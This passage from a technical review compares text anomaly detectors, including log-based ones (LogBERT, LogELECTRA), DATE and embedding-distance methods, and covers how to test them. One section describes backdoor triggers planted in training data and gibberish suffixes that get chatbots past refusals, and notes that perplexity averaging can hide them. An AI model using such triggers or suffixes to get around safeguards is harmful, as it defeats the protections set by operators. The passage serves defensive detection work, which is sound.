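The figures in this table indicate which kinds of novel text the scores are likely to miss. They come from different datasets and methods, so comparing them doesn't show which kinds are harder to detect.

| Kind of novelty | Signal available | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| New topic, narrow familiar text | Many words that familiar text seldom uses | Usually good; DATE scored 84.0 to 95.9 on AG News |
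| New topic, varied familiar text | Unusual combinations of familiar words | Often poor; DATE scored 51.5 on for-sale posts |
| New source with similar content | Small differences in many words | Good for perplexity; weaker for classifier confidence |
| Shuffled words | Unlikely neighbours | Best with left-to-right prediction; poor with the contrastive loss |
| A single grammatical error | One or two unlikely words | Often lost in an average; word scores may still show it |
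| Common metaphor | Hardly any, since the phrase is familiar | DATE does little better than guessing |
| New author | Punctuation and word choice, often mixed with subject | Good if the subject differs too; otherwise uncertain |
| Repetitive text | Unusually low surprisal | Perplexity may reverse the ranking |

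## System logs and deliberately altered text

Programs write logs, which are running records of what they do, and operators search them for signs of faults. Most lines are routine and few faults have labels, so logs are a natural use for one-class detectors. *Loghub* (2020), a collection of log datasets, gives an example from a file system that spreads data over many machines. The line contains this message:

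> Received block blk_3587508140051953248 of size 6710.

Each log line gives the time, a severity level and the name of a component, followed by the message. The fixed part of the message, "Received block … of size …", comes from the program's source code and is called the template. The block number and the size change from line to line.

A log parser, such as the widely used Drain, finds the templates and gives each one a number, or log key. A stretch of log then becomes a sequence such as 5, 5, 22, 11, 9. A model can treat this sequence as a sentence in a language with a very small vocabulary, so masked-token prediction works on it without changes.

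### LogBERT: restoring hidden events

Guo, Yuan and Wu (2021), in *LogBERT*, trained a two-layer network in this way on about 5,000 normal sequences per dataset. The detector works as follows:

1. In training, hide a share of the log keys in each sequence and predict them from the keys on both sides.
2. As a second task, pull the vector that represents the whole sequence towards the average vector of all normal sequences.
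3. In use, hide the same share of keys in a new sequence and list the g most likely keys for each gap.
4. Count a miss whenever the true key isn't in the list, and flag the sequence if there are more than r misses.

Guo and colleagues tested it on logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) and from two supercomputers, Blue Gene/L (BGL) and Thunderbird. Each HDFS sequence contains all the events for one block of data, 19 on average. They cut the supercomputer logs into five-minute windows for BGL and one-minute windows for Thunderbird, with hundreds of events in each window.

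| F1 | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogBERT | 82.3 | 90.8 | 96.6 |
| Hidden keys only | 78.1 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| Distance task only | 4.6 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| DeepLog | 77.3 | 86.1 | 93.1 |
| Isolation forest | 60.5 | 30.7 | 3.2 |

DeepLog is an older method that predicts each log key from the ones before it. Masked prediction accounts for nearly all of LogBERT's performance, and the second task helps noticeably only on HDFS, where LogBERT detected 78.1% of the abnormal sessions. Its precision of 87.0% implies about 1,240 false alarms among 553,366 normal sessions, or 0.2%.

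Guo and colleagues tuned g, r and the share of hidden keys on a small validation set. If that set contained anomalies, the tuning used information that the one-class setting doesn't allow. The rule can also miss a single odd event, either because the random mask doesn't cover it or because r is above zero. *LAnoBERT* (2021) avoids the problem with random masking by masking every token of a log in turn and combining the largest errors. It also stores the scores of logs it has already processed, which saves a lot of computation because logs are so repetitive.

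### LogELECTRA: judging one line

A parser discards the parameters, and a template that never appeared in training has no useful key. Yamanaka, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *LogELECTRA*, therefore apply replaced-token detection to the words of a single line. Their program replaces numbers, dates, addresses and file paths with standard symbols, then trains a generator and a discriminator on normal lines. As in ELECTRA, it masks 15% of the tokens. The anomaly score of a line with N tokens is

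−(1/N) Σᵢ ln D(xᵢ)

where D(xᵢ) is the probability that token i is original. The paper prints 1 − D in place of D, which would give the most normal lines the highest scores. This contradicts its own description, so anyone rebuilding the method should use D.

Because of the logarithm, a single improbable word raises LogELECTRA's score more than DATE's. Suppose a ten-word line has nine words with a probability of 0.97 and one with 0.03, while every word in a second line has 0.87. DATE's average gives the first line an anomaly score of 0.12 and the second 0.13, so the line with the improbable word looks slightly more normal. LogELECTRA's formula gives 0.38 and 0.14. This suits logs, where a single word, such as "uncorrectable" in place of "corrected", may be the only difference between an anomalous line and a normal one.

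The other methods in the comparison score groups of lines, so Yamanaka and colleagues flagged a group if LogELECTRA flagged any line in it. The table gives F1 for groups of 100 lines, first with a random split between training and test data, then with the earliest 80% of the log used for training and the rest for testing.

| F1, random / by time | BGL | Spirit | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogELECTRA | 96.3 / 67.4 | 96.0 / 79.2 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
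| DeepLog | 83.8 / 31.7 | 82.6 / 39.7 | 89.8 / 76.6 |
| CNN trained with fault labels | 97.6 / 95.1 | 99.8 / 79.6 | 99.5 / 89.1 |

The split by time is closer to real use, and on it LogELECTRA beats DeepLog by a wide margin on two of the three systems. But on BGL, LogELECTRA flagged 29% of the normal groups. Yamanaka and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise F1, which requires labelled faults, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. They didn't compare LogELECTRA with LogBERT.

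A poor detector can get a high F1 score when faults are common. On Spirit logs grouped by hour and split at random, DeepLog scored 89.6, but it flagged every abnormal hour and 94% of the normal ones. The printed figures imply that about 80% of those hours contained a fault, so a detector that flagged every hour would score about 89. LogELECTRA's 93.5 in the same test is less than 5 points above that.

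The share of groups that contain faults depends on how log lines are grouped. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) reports faults in 81.7% of Spirit's test groups when each group covers an hour, and in 3.5% when each has 100 lines. Both figures are for splits by time. Two F1 scores for Spirit may therefore come from very different tests.

### When one line is enough

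A log line such as "uncorrectable memory error" is suspicious wherever it occurs. Other faults appear only in the sequence of lines. For example, deleting a block of data is routine, but not if the system never finished copying it. Guo and colleagues argue that the same is true of attacks, where every entry can look normal even though the series of operations is abnormal.

In the common log datasets, a single line is usually enough to identify an anomaly. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) found that more than 99% of the anomalies in Thunderbird and Spirit can be identified from the log template alone. Nearly all of Thunderbird's anomalies share one template. BGL seems to be an exception, because more than 91% of its anomalies occur in an unusual context for most of the thresholds tried.

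But a line can be odd both by itself and in its context. The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* tests a simple rule on BGL that flags any line whose template didn't occur in a random 1% of the normal lines. The rule catches 99.95% of the abnormal lines and wrongly flags 0.11% of the normal ones, for an F1 of 99.3. A detector can therefore find almost all of the abnormal lines in BGL without using their context, though the context may also be unusual.

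A false-alarm rate of 0.11% per line is a bigger problem for groups of lines. If the errors were independent, about 10% of normal 100-line groups would contain at least one false alarm. The errors probably cluster, which would make the share smaller.

Faults that do depend on context are harder to find. In one comparison, *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) reports F1 scores on these faults of around 27 for DeepLog, 35 for its own method and about 15 for older methods. These faults should justify using a sequence model, but the popular datasets contain few of them.

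### Counts and simple rules against deep models

The repository accompanies *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024). The review examined six public datasets and concluded that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events, and that simple techniques detect them well. HDFS is a clear example. LogBERT's results in the last row come from its own paper, which used a similar amount of training data but a different test set.

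| Rule on HDFS | Faults caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type not seen in training | 36.0% | 0.02% | 52.7 |
| Sequence length not seen in training | 37.0% | 0.01% | 53.9 |
| Unusual pairs of neighbouring events | 80.4% | 0.24% | 85.4 |
| Unusual event counts | 99.0% | 0.25% | 95.6 |
| LogBERT | 78.1% | 0.22% | 82.3 |

The fourth rule counts how often each event occurs in a session and ignores the order of events. It takes three seconds to run. The test labels may have influenced its threshold, but that is unlikely to explain its 13-point lead over LogBERT. In *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, Wu, Li and Khomh (2024) switched inputs to a Transformer on and off and similarly found that which events occurred mattered most, while their order and timing added little.

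Repetition makes HDFS even easier. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found only 589 different sets of event counts in the dataset's 575,061 sessions. With a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same counts as at least one training session, so a detector could do very well by looking up each test session's counts in the training data.

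Xiao and colleagues then kept all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split. They measured average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, for six classifiers trained with fault labels. A recurrent network's score fell from 99.9 to 62.7. Logistic regression on the counts, a much simpler model, fell from 99.1 to 86.7 but had the highest score of the six. On BGL, training on the first 70% of the log and testing on the rest lowered the recurrent network's score from 94.6 to 23.6. Nearly half of BGL's templates first appear in the last 30%.

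They didn't run LogBERT or LogELECTRA, so the size of the drop for a one-class detector is unknown. But a smaller test in *TriCalRAG* (2026) also found a drop. DeepLog's F1 was 91.3 when the normal test sequences included ones from training, and 69.8 when they didn't. The second figure is based on only 120 incidents.

Simple rules also fail on some logs. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) compares four fast detectors on seven datasets. One of them counts the terms in a line or session that didn't occur in training. With clean training data, it had a near-perfect AUROC on logs from Liberty, another supercomputer, but it did poorly on HDFS and failed on a new dataset called LO2Token. In LO2Token, the lines typical of a fault also appear in normal runs, though less often, so they contain no new words.

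No detector or way of preparing the data was best in every case, and the choice of dataset affected the results more than any other choice, so it is hard to recommend LogBERT or LogELECTRA in general. An operator can first check for unseen templates and compare event counts, which takes minutes, and then see whether a trained model finds any faults that these checks miss.

Large language models have raised the scores again, at least when they can learn from labelled faults. Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, fine-tuned several models on earlier logs and tested them on later ones. The best averaged an F1 of about 99 across BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird. Prompting a model without training it gave an F1 of only 58 to 61. That model was apparently Llama 2, from 2023, so the result is poor evidence about current models.

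Some of these models reached 99.8 on BGL, far above anything Xiao and colleagues measured on later BGL logs. Larger models may handle new wording better because they can use the meaning of a word like "failed" in a template they weren't trained on. Differences in grouping and in the test period could also explain much of the gap, and nobody has yet run both sets of models on the same split.

### Finding a clean log to learn from

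All the one-class results assume that the training logs are normal. Nyyssölä and colleagues removed the faults from the training data in half their runs, which raised the average AUROC from 53.8 to 70.2. Without this step, the term-counting rule dropped to exactly 50 because the terms it had to detect were already in its vocabulary.

In *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests*, Niranjan Mysore (2026) argues that companies rarely have such a clean record, particularly after an upgrade or a new installation. In one outage, a host had stopped saving its settings to disk two years before anyone noticed. A warning about unsaved settings recurred about every five minutes for days before the restart that caused the outage. A detector trained on that week's logs would have learned to treat the warning as normal.

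Niranjan Mysore's own system, LOGOS, works without a baseline of normal logs. It links faults that share a component or identifier, then orders them by time. On 25 company outages and 12 from open-source software, it recovered 76% of the relevant items on average while discarding a median of 99.8% of the background. Operators without clean logs could use it as an alternative, but its results aren't evidence about masking because it looks for the origin of a failure and doesn't score novelty.

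### Words changed or inserted on purpose

Most log faults are accidental. Xiao and colleagues note that the HDFS and BGL labels mark failures and alerts, not attacks. In their tests, they assume that nobody has tampered with the logs. Detecting deliberately altered text is a different kind of problem because the person altering it can adapt to the detector.

Three kinds of alteration have received much attention. An adversarial word swap changes a few words so that a classifier gives the wrong answer, while a reader would notice little difference. A trigger is a word or phrase that makes a model misbehave because somebody planted examples of it in the training data. The third is gibberish that, added to a prompt, gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse.

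Triggers are the simplest case for a language model. *ONION*, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), removes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

fᵢ = (perplexity of the text) − (perplexity without word i)

A meaningless word in an ordinary sentence has a high fᵢ, and the program deletes the word before the classifier receives the text. The method needs one pass per word, plus one for the full text.

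A trigger is less likely to exceed a fixed threshold for fᵢ in a long text than in a short one. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average surprisal of 4 and the trigger has a surprisal of 12. Removing the trigger lowers the perplexity from 113 to 55 in a text with ten ordinary tokens, but only from 57 to 55 in a text with 200. Rare surnames also have a high surprisal, so a threshold low enough to find triggers in long articles would delete many players' names from match reports.

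Averaging can also hide gibberish in a prompt. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 3, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with an average of 10, its overall perplexity is 65, which is within the range of an unusual but legitimate prompt. A window over the last 20 tokens has a perplexity of about 22,000.

False alarms are the main difficulty. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that ordinary prompts vary too much for a plain perplexity threshold to work well. They got better results from a classifier that used both perplexity and length, but it had to train on examples of attacks. Its results therefore don't carry over to the one-class setting and may not carry over to new kinds of attack.

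Methods that flag single words can also raise many false alarms, as DiFA did when detecting gibberish in text messages. That gibberish was random typing, which may not be a good stand-in for strings optimised against a model.

Detecting word swaps requires a different signal, since the new word may be quite likely. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents MLMD, which hides words, uses a masked language model to fill the gaps, and passes the results to the classifier under attack. The classifier usually keeps its answer if the text is ordinary, but if a word has been swapped, replacing it often changes the answer back.

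MLMD therefore measures how stable the classifier is rather than how unlikely the text is, so it can in principle catch a fluent word swap that perplexity would miss. But it only works if there is a classifier to protect, and the classifier may also be unstable on unaltered text near the border between two classes.

Scores based only on probability have trouble detecting fluent alterations. If the altered text is as likely as ordinary text, no threshold will separate the two. Altered text can even score as more likely than ordinary text, as it did when Arora and colleagues tested sentence pairs with one word replaced by its opposite.

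### Novelty is not malice

A detector trained on familiar text can estimate whether a new text is unusual, but not whether it is harmful. A fraudulent email that copies a bank's standard letter gets a low anomaly score from a detector trained on the bank's letters, and a dangerous request in plain English has low perplexity. Harmless text can also be unusual. A software update fills the log with new templates, and a customer's message in Welsh may get a very high anomaly score.

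Spirit is an extreme case among log datasets because about two thirds of its lines are labeled as anomalies, so faults are the more familiar text to a model trained on all of it. Detectors that Nyyssölä and colleagues trained on the unfiltered Spirit logs generally did worse than guessing. The scores still measured how rare a line was, but rare lines in that log were more often harmless.

Attacks in the training data cause a similar error on a smaller scale, as happened with the mislabelled web requests that Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin found.

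An operator who wants to stop a known kind of harm should train a classifier on labelled examples of it or write a rule. A novelty score is more useful for harms nobody has listed yet, provided that the operator sends flagged texts to a person or a second check instead of blocking them outright.

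## Choosing between a pretext score and a distance between embeddings

The owner of the sports detector doesn't have to train a language model at all. An embedding detector takes a pretrained model as it is, uses it to turn each text into a vector (an embedding), and flags texts whose vectors lie far from the familiar ones. It works as follows:

1. Run every item in the sports archive through the pretrained model, which produces a vector for each token.
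2. Combine these into one vector for the whole item, a step called pooling. The program can average the token vectors or keep only one, such as the last.
3. Store the vectors.
4. Turn each new item into a vector in the same way and compare it with the stored ones.

The simplest anomaly score is the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. Xiao and Fan use k = 3. This score can be misleading if some subjects in the archive are more tightly clustered than others. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing distances. Leaving out a smoothing step, it is

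LOF(x) ≈ (average distance from x to its neighbours) / (average distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours)

Suppose the archive has many similar football stories and only a few, quite different, sailing reports:

| New item | Distance to its neighbours | Neighbours' distance to their own | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sailing report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Story about a football club's debts | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

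Plain distance ranks the sailing report as more novel than the story about debts, and LOF reverses that order. A third detector, LUNAR, replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns to compute a score from the distances to a text's neighbours. It trains on the familiar vectors and on artificial ones that represent novel text.

The owner could also prompt a large language model with a description or some samples of the familiar text and ask it for an anomaly score, without using embeddings.

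### DATE against 16 embedding detectors

*NLP-ADBench* compares 19 methods on eight datasets. Three methods, including DATE, work directly on the text. The other 16 pair one of eight vector detectors with embeddings from either BERT or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. All of them train on 70% of the familiar texts with default settings, and the results are averages over three runs.

| AUROC by novel class | DATE | OpenAI, LUNAR | OpenAI, LOF | BERT, LUNAR |
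|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 94.0 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 69.5 |
| Spam emails | 97.0 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 84.2 |
| Entertainment (BBC News) | 90.3 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| World news (AG News) | 81.2 | 92.3 | 89.1 | 76.9 |
| Food articles (N24News) | 74.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 62.8 |
| Fear, among other emotions | 62.9 | 93.3 | 73.0 | 51.9 |
| Negative Yelp reviews | 60.9 | 94.5 | 87.3 | 65.2 |
| Negative film reviews | 51.9 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
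| Average | 76.6 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 |

DATE wins on both kinds of spam and loses to OpenAI's embeddings with LUNAR on everything else. In the paper's table, DATE also beats BERT with LUNAR on six of the eight datasets, and its average is higher than that of any BERT-based method. BERT is a Transformer, so these results don't support the paper's conclusion that two-step methods with embeddings from Transformer models consistently beat methods that work on the text directly. The two-step methods' advantage therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's embeddings rather than from measuring distances.

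The two largest gaps, for fear and for Yelp reviews, are also doubtful. The test set for fear has about 105,000 familiar texts and 11,800 novel ones. An AUROC of 93.3 means that, on average, about 7,100 familiar texts rank above a novel one. If the same 7,100 ranked above every novel text, the AUPRC would be about 41, and no other order would make it much lower. The printed AUPRC is 31.1, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. The Yelp figures have the same problem. OpenAI with LOF, whose results are consistent, still beats DATE by 10 points on fear and 26 on Yelp reviews. The embeddings are probably better on both, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

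### Do telltale words explain the results?

*NLP-ADBench* attributes DATE's success on text messages to telltale words. Its examples of spam contain phone numbers, codes and phrases such as "Urgent! Please call", whereas an out-of-place news story may contain no unusual words. To check this, the paper measures how strongly the 20 tokens most typical of the novel class set that class apart in each dataset. It concludes that DATE has an advantage on datasets of short texts where this measure is high.

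The measurements fit this explanation poorly. The emotion dataset has the highest value, 0.087, and its texts are as short as the text messages, yet DATE does badly on it. Spam emails have the third-lowest value, 0.024, and are nearly twelve times as long as the text messages, but DATE gets its best result on them.

DATE's score depends on how improbable a word is in its context, and a word can be typical of the novel class without being improbable there. "Afraid" may be a telltale word for fear, but after "I feel" it is about as plausible as "angry". DATE's score saturates for plausible words, so it would barely change. A premium-rate phone number in a message between friends is much less likely. This explanation fits both datasets, but nobody has tested it by measuring how improbable the telltale words are under DATE.

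### When anomalies have one another as neighbours

Spam is also difficult for neighbour-based detectors. *TAD-Bench* tests eight embedding models with eight detectors and leaves the anomalies in the reference data. With OpenAI's three embedding models and default settings, nearest-neighbour distance gets an AUROC of only 17 to 32 on spam text messages. The spam forms compact clusters, so the nearest neighbours of a spam message are usually other spam messages, and the detector rates it as more normal than an ordinary message.

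The spam emails allow an unusually direct comparison because *TAD-Bench* uses *NLP-ADBench*'s version of the dataset, with 3,432 ordinary emails and 146 spam emails. Both papers apply LOF with default settings to the same OpenAI embeddings. LOF scores 92.6 when the reference data is clean and 40.5 when it includes the spam. Spam makes up only 4% of the data, but there are more than enough spam emails for each to have close neighbours.

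Contamination has less effect on detectors that don't search for neighbours. ECOD checks whether each number in a vector is unusually high or low for the collection. On the contaminated data, it scores 94.9 for emails with the same embeddings and reaches 88.2 for text messages with an older OpenAI model. DATE lost only five or six points at 10% contamination in its own paper's test, but the contamination there was news from other topics, which is probably less repetitive than spam.

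Embedding distance can rank normal text as more anomalous than outliers even when the reference set contains no outliers. Xiao and Fan used only ordinary text messages as the reference, and nearest-neighbour distance on BERT embeddings still scored 33.4. This may be because ordinary messages full of slang and abbreviations lie further from one another in BERT's embedding space than spam lies from them.

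### The best of 33 embeddings

In the August 2026 version of their benchmark, Xiao and Fan report an average AUROC of 69.4 for DATE and 90.7 for nearest neighbours. The second figure takes the best of 33 embeddings for each dataset. Finding the best one requires the test labels, so an owner without labelled novel texts can't know which to use. Averaged over all the embeddings, nearest neighbours score 77.7. On text messages, the best embedding scores 94.6 and the average is 74.6.

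DATE also has no result for Reuters news, where most embedding detectors do well. The next table excludes Reuters for every method so that the averages cover the same 11 tasks.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, BERT | 68.6 |
| DATE | 69.4 |
| LOF, BERT | 75.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, average over 33 embeddings | 77.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, best embedding for each task | 90.2 |

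The lead over DATE shrinks from about 21 points to 8 when nobody picks the embedding by its test results. Xiao and Fan ran another experiment that supports the smaller figure. They chose the embedding in advance, from a version of the language model Mistral adapted to produce embeddings, and gave the detector only 1,000 familiar texts per task. On a sample of the test texts, nearest neighbours averaged 77.9 over the same 11 tasks.

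They also found that the results for different detectors and embeddings follow a few common patterns, so someone can predict many of them after measuring a few. This saves computing time, but even those few measurements need labelled anomalies.

More complicated detectors add little once the embeddings are good. With the best embedding for each task, an autoencoder averages 89.5 over all 12 tasks and Deep SVDD averages 85.0, both below nearest neighbours.

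DATE no longer leads on spam in this benchmark. It scores 72.9 on text messages, compared with 94.0 in *NLP-ADBench* on messages from the same collection, with about 3,000 training messages in each. As with the for-sale posts, one possible cause is how the text was prepared, since removing numbers would delete the phone numbers and prices that help identify spam. It is therefore safer to keep digits and punctuation when using DATE to detect spam.

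### Combining several embedding models

Since no embedding is best in every case, a detector can use several at once. In *Beyond a Single Perspective*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder for each embedding model, with a contrastive loss that makes the autoencoders' internal vectors for the same text match. A new text scores high if the autoencoders reconstruct its embeddings badly or if its internal vectors don't match. A small network sets the weight of each embedding model.

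| AUROC | DATE | OpenAI, LUNAR | Three OpenAI models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 96.7 | 71.8 | 88.7 |
| Spam emails | 96.4 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| AG News | 78.4 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Film reviews | 48.7 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Hate speech | 60.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 72.6 | 82.9 | 87.4 |

Liu and colleagues report the best result on nine of ten datasets, but they count whichever of their two sets of embedding models did better on each dataset. The set in the table gives the best result on eight. The other set, which mixes models from different developers, does worse than guessing on offensive tweets, so adding models can also make results worse. Most of the gain comes from the contrastive loss. Removing it lowers the result on film reviews from 83.8 to 65.9, while giving every embedding model equal weight changes the result by less than 0.1 points.

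In this study, DATE keeps its lead on spam text messages but not on emails. On the film reviews, OpenAI's embeddings with LUNAR score 82.6 here and 64.7 in *NLP-ADBench*, although both use the same dataset and embedding model. This 18-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between methods, so it is risky to read too much into any one figure.

### Asking a language model directly

Xiao and Fan used Mistral and Llama 3 to repeat the prompting test from the for-sale posts on their other datasets. For comparison, they ran nearest neighbours and an autoencoder on embeddings from adapted versions of the same models.

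| AUROC | Best prompted model | Best embedding detector |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, negative as novel | 73.1 | 54.7 |
| Film-review sentences, negative as novel | 82.1 | 55.6 |
| Spam text messages | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Reuters topics | 56.0 | 95.8 |
| Wikipedia categories, average of five tasks | 50.9 | 97.1 |

The language models do better than the embedding detectors on sentiment but worse on most other tasks. Xiao and Fan suggest that a language model can infer directly whether a review is positive, while an embedding detector works only if positive and negative reviews form separate groups. Two reviews of the same film can have very similar vectors even if one critic loved it and the other hated it.

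The poor results elsewhere are weak evidence against prompting. Llama 3 scored exactly 50.00 on three datasets, which is what a detector gets by giving every text the same score. Both models are also small and old.

Larger models do much better. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on five *NLP-ADBench* datasets in *AD-LLM*. They gave the model the names of the familiar categories instead of sample texts, and in a second test they also named the novel category.

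| AUROC | Familiar categories named | Novel category named too | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.3 | 92.9 | 92.3 |
| BBC News | 95.7 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| N24News | 76.7 | 99.0 | 83.2 |
| Film reviews | 93.5 | 96.7 | 73.7 |
| Spam text messages | 79.4 | 98.6 | 94.0 |

Only the first column fits the one-class setting, because naming the novel category tells the model what to look for. Even the names of the familiar categories can help a lot, since a model that knows the familiar texts are positive reviews can easily guess that a negative one is novel. Guessing which articles don't belong to any of two dozen news categories is harder, and GPT-4o trails the embeddings on that task. On spam, it trails DATE by almost 15 points until the prompt mentions spam. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better.

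A newer model isn't always better, however. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a user's next message whether they were unhappy with a chatbot's reply. Of the 824 messages in their data, 17.8% follow a reply that the user had marked as unsatisfactory, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 17.8. GPT-5.1 reached 26.1 at best, while LOF on OpenAI embeddings reached 32.8, about the same as a small BERT model trained on labelled examples (33.2).

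The input mattered more than the detector in that study. LOF scored 20.0 on the user's message alone and 32.8 when the user's previous message was included. Saito and colleagues give the example of a user who replies "SHORTER" to a draft. That word isn't strange by itself, but it differs sharply from the detailed request before it. The 32.8 is the best result from many combinations on a small dataset, so the exact ranking could easily change.

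### How fair the comparison is

DATE is a small model that learns only from the familiar texts, at most a few hundred thousand in these tests. The methods it is compared with use models pretrained on vast amounts of text. This difference doesn't matter to an owner who only wants the best detector, since anyone can download or rent a pretrained model. But it means that the benchmarks can't show whether distances between embeddings are a better idea than pretext scores.

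In all three benchmarks that include DATE, it is the only pretext score. They leave out the BERT models that Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on familiar text and found to beat DATE in their own tests. A fair comparison would use one pretrained network to score the same texts both by its masked-token loss after fine-tuning and by the distances between its embeddings, with all settings chosen without test labels.

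Default settings may also put DATE at a disadvantage on long documents. N24News articles average 1,034 tokens. With the 128-token limit it uses for AG News, DATE would process about an eighth of an average article, whereas OpenAI's embedding models accept up to 8,191 tokens. In some tests, DATE also had to learn several topics at once, which tends to weaken its score.

The models may have been pretrained on the test texts, since AG News, 20 Newsgroups and the IMDb reviews have been public for many years. This matters most for prompting, because a model that has memorised a review and its label can repeat the label. An embedding model may group articles from its training data unusually well, although that training doesn't teach it which of them would be novel to a sports archive. Testing on texts written after the models were trained would show how much this exposure helps.

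### Speed, cost and privacy

DATE must first train on the archive, but then scores a news item in about 0.005 seconds. An embedding detector needs little or no training, and its speed depends mostly on the embedding model. *TAD-Bench* measured how long several models took to embed the 3,578 emails, running the open models on a gaming graphics card. The last column gives the highest AUROC the paper reports for each model on spam emails after tuning the detectors, so it is somewhat optimistic.

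| Embedding model | Parameters | Time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 23 million | 4 s | 96.7 |
| BERT | 110 million | 65 s | 77.5 |
| OpenAI, large | not published | 206 s | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 746 s | 91.7 |

The smallest model is the fastest and does as well as OpenAI's on this task. It does worse on false claims about COVID-19, where it scores 84.1 and OpenAI's large model scores 95.4. No model does well on hate speech or offensive tweets, where scores rarely exceed 60. *TAD-Bench* attributes this to missing context, since whether a short tweet is offensive can depend on the conversation around it.

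Storage can also matter. The 66,000 training texts from AG News take up about 0.8 gigabytes as OpenAI vectors of 3,072 numbers each. *NLP-ADBench* reports that compressing the vectors to 768 numbers lowered LUNAR's AUROC only from 90.7 to 89.0 but didn't make detection faster. Prompting is the slowest and most expensive option for a large stream of texts, because a large model has to process the instructions with every text.

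OpenAI's embeddings and most of the strongest language models require sending every text to an outside company, and for embeddings that includes the whole archive. This may rule them out for medical notes or internal emails. DATE, MiniLM and other open models can run on the archive owner's computers. If a company withdraws its embedding model, the owner has to embed the whole archive again with another one, since vectors from different models aren't comparable.

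### Which method for which task

| Task | Start with | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| New topics, clean archive | Embeddings with LOF or LUNAR | Choose the embedding model without using test labels |
| Spam, codes or odd formatting | DATE, with an embedding detector for comparison | Keep digits and punctuation |
| Change of sentiment | A prompted language model | Slow and expensive for large volumes |
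| Archive that may contain repeated anomalies | DATE or ECOD | Nearest neighbours and LOF may reverse the ranking |
| Confidential text | DATE or an open embedding model | Small embedding models are weaker on subtle differences |
| Marking the suspicious words | DATE | The marks don't fully explain the alarm |
| Offensive language | A classifier trained on labelled examples | It may need the surrounding conversation |

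For the sports archive, an open embedding model with LOF is the best starting point, because court reports differ from sports news mainly in topic and the owner can set up this method in an afternoon. DATE is worth adding if the stream also contains spam or garbled text, or if editors want to see which words raised the score.

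## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

The owner of the sports archive now has a candidate, an open embedding model with LOF, and perhaps DATE alongside it. Published averages don't show how often either will catch a court report in this particular stream, or what score should trigger an alarm. To find out, the owner has to run a test on texts from the stream itself:

1. Split the archive by date. Train on the oldest 70%, keep the next 15% for setting the threshold and save the latest 15% for the final test. Put all versions of a story in the same part.
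2. Collect several kinds of novel text, such as court reports from the same news agency, advertisements, recipes and garbled text. Decide for each kind whether the detector should flag it. Fans' posts might belong on the list of texts to accept.
3. Fix the text cleaning, the model, the score and the length of training before scoring any novel text.
4. Train with at least five random seeds.
5. Set the threshold on the held-out familiar text.
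6. Report the false-alarm rate, and the detection rate for each kind of novel text separately.

The last step matters because an average can hide a complete failure. A detector that catches all the advertisements, recipes, garbled items and business stories but no court reports still averages 80% over the five kinds.

The number of texts limits how precise the results can be. A detection rate of 80% measured on 100 court reports has a standard error of 4 points, and halving that takes 400 reports. Results also vary with the random seed. If repeated runs of each method have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods' five-run averages has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is as large as DATE's gain from adding mask-pattern classification.

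### Settings chosen with the answers in hand

Trying several configurations and keeping the one that does best on the novel texts uses information that the one-class setting rules out, so the reported result will be too high.

*Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) studied one such choice, how a detector alters its training data. The study ran three image detectors on up to 420 tasks. One of them predicts which alteration produced an image, as Golan and El-Yaniv's method does, so it is closely related to mask-pattern classification. The table gives this detector's AUROC on small photographs, with a row for each alteration used in training and a column for each kind of anomaly in the test.

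| | Patch removed | Image flipped | Colours inverted | Another kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a patch | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Invert colours | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| Combined shifts, flips and rotations | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

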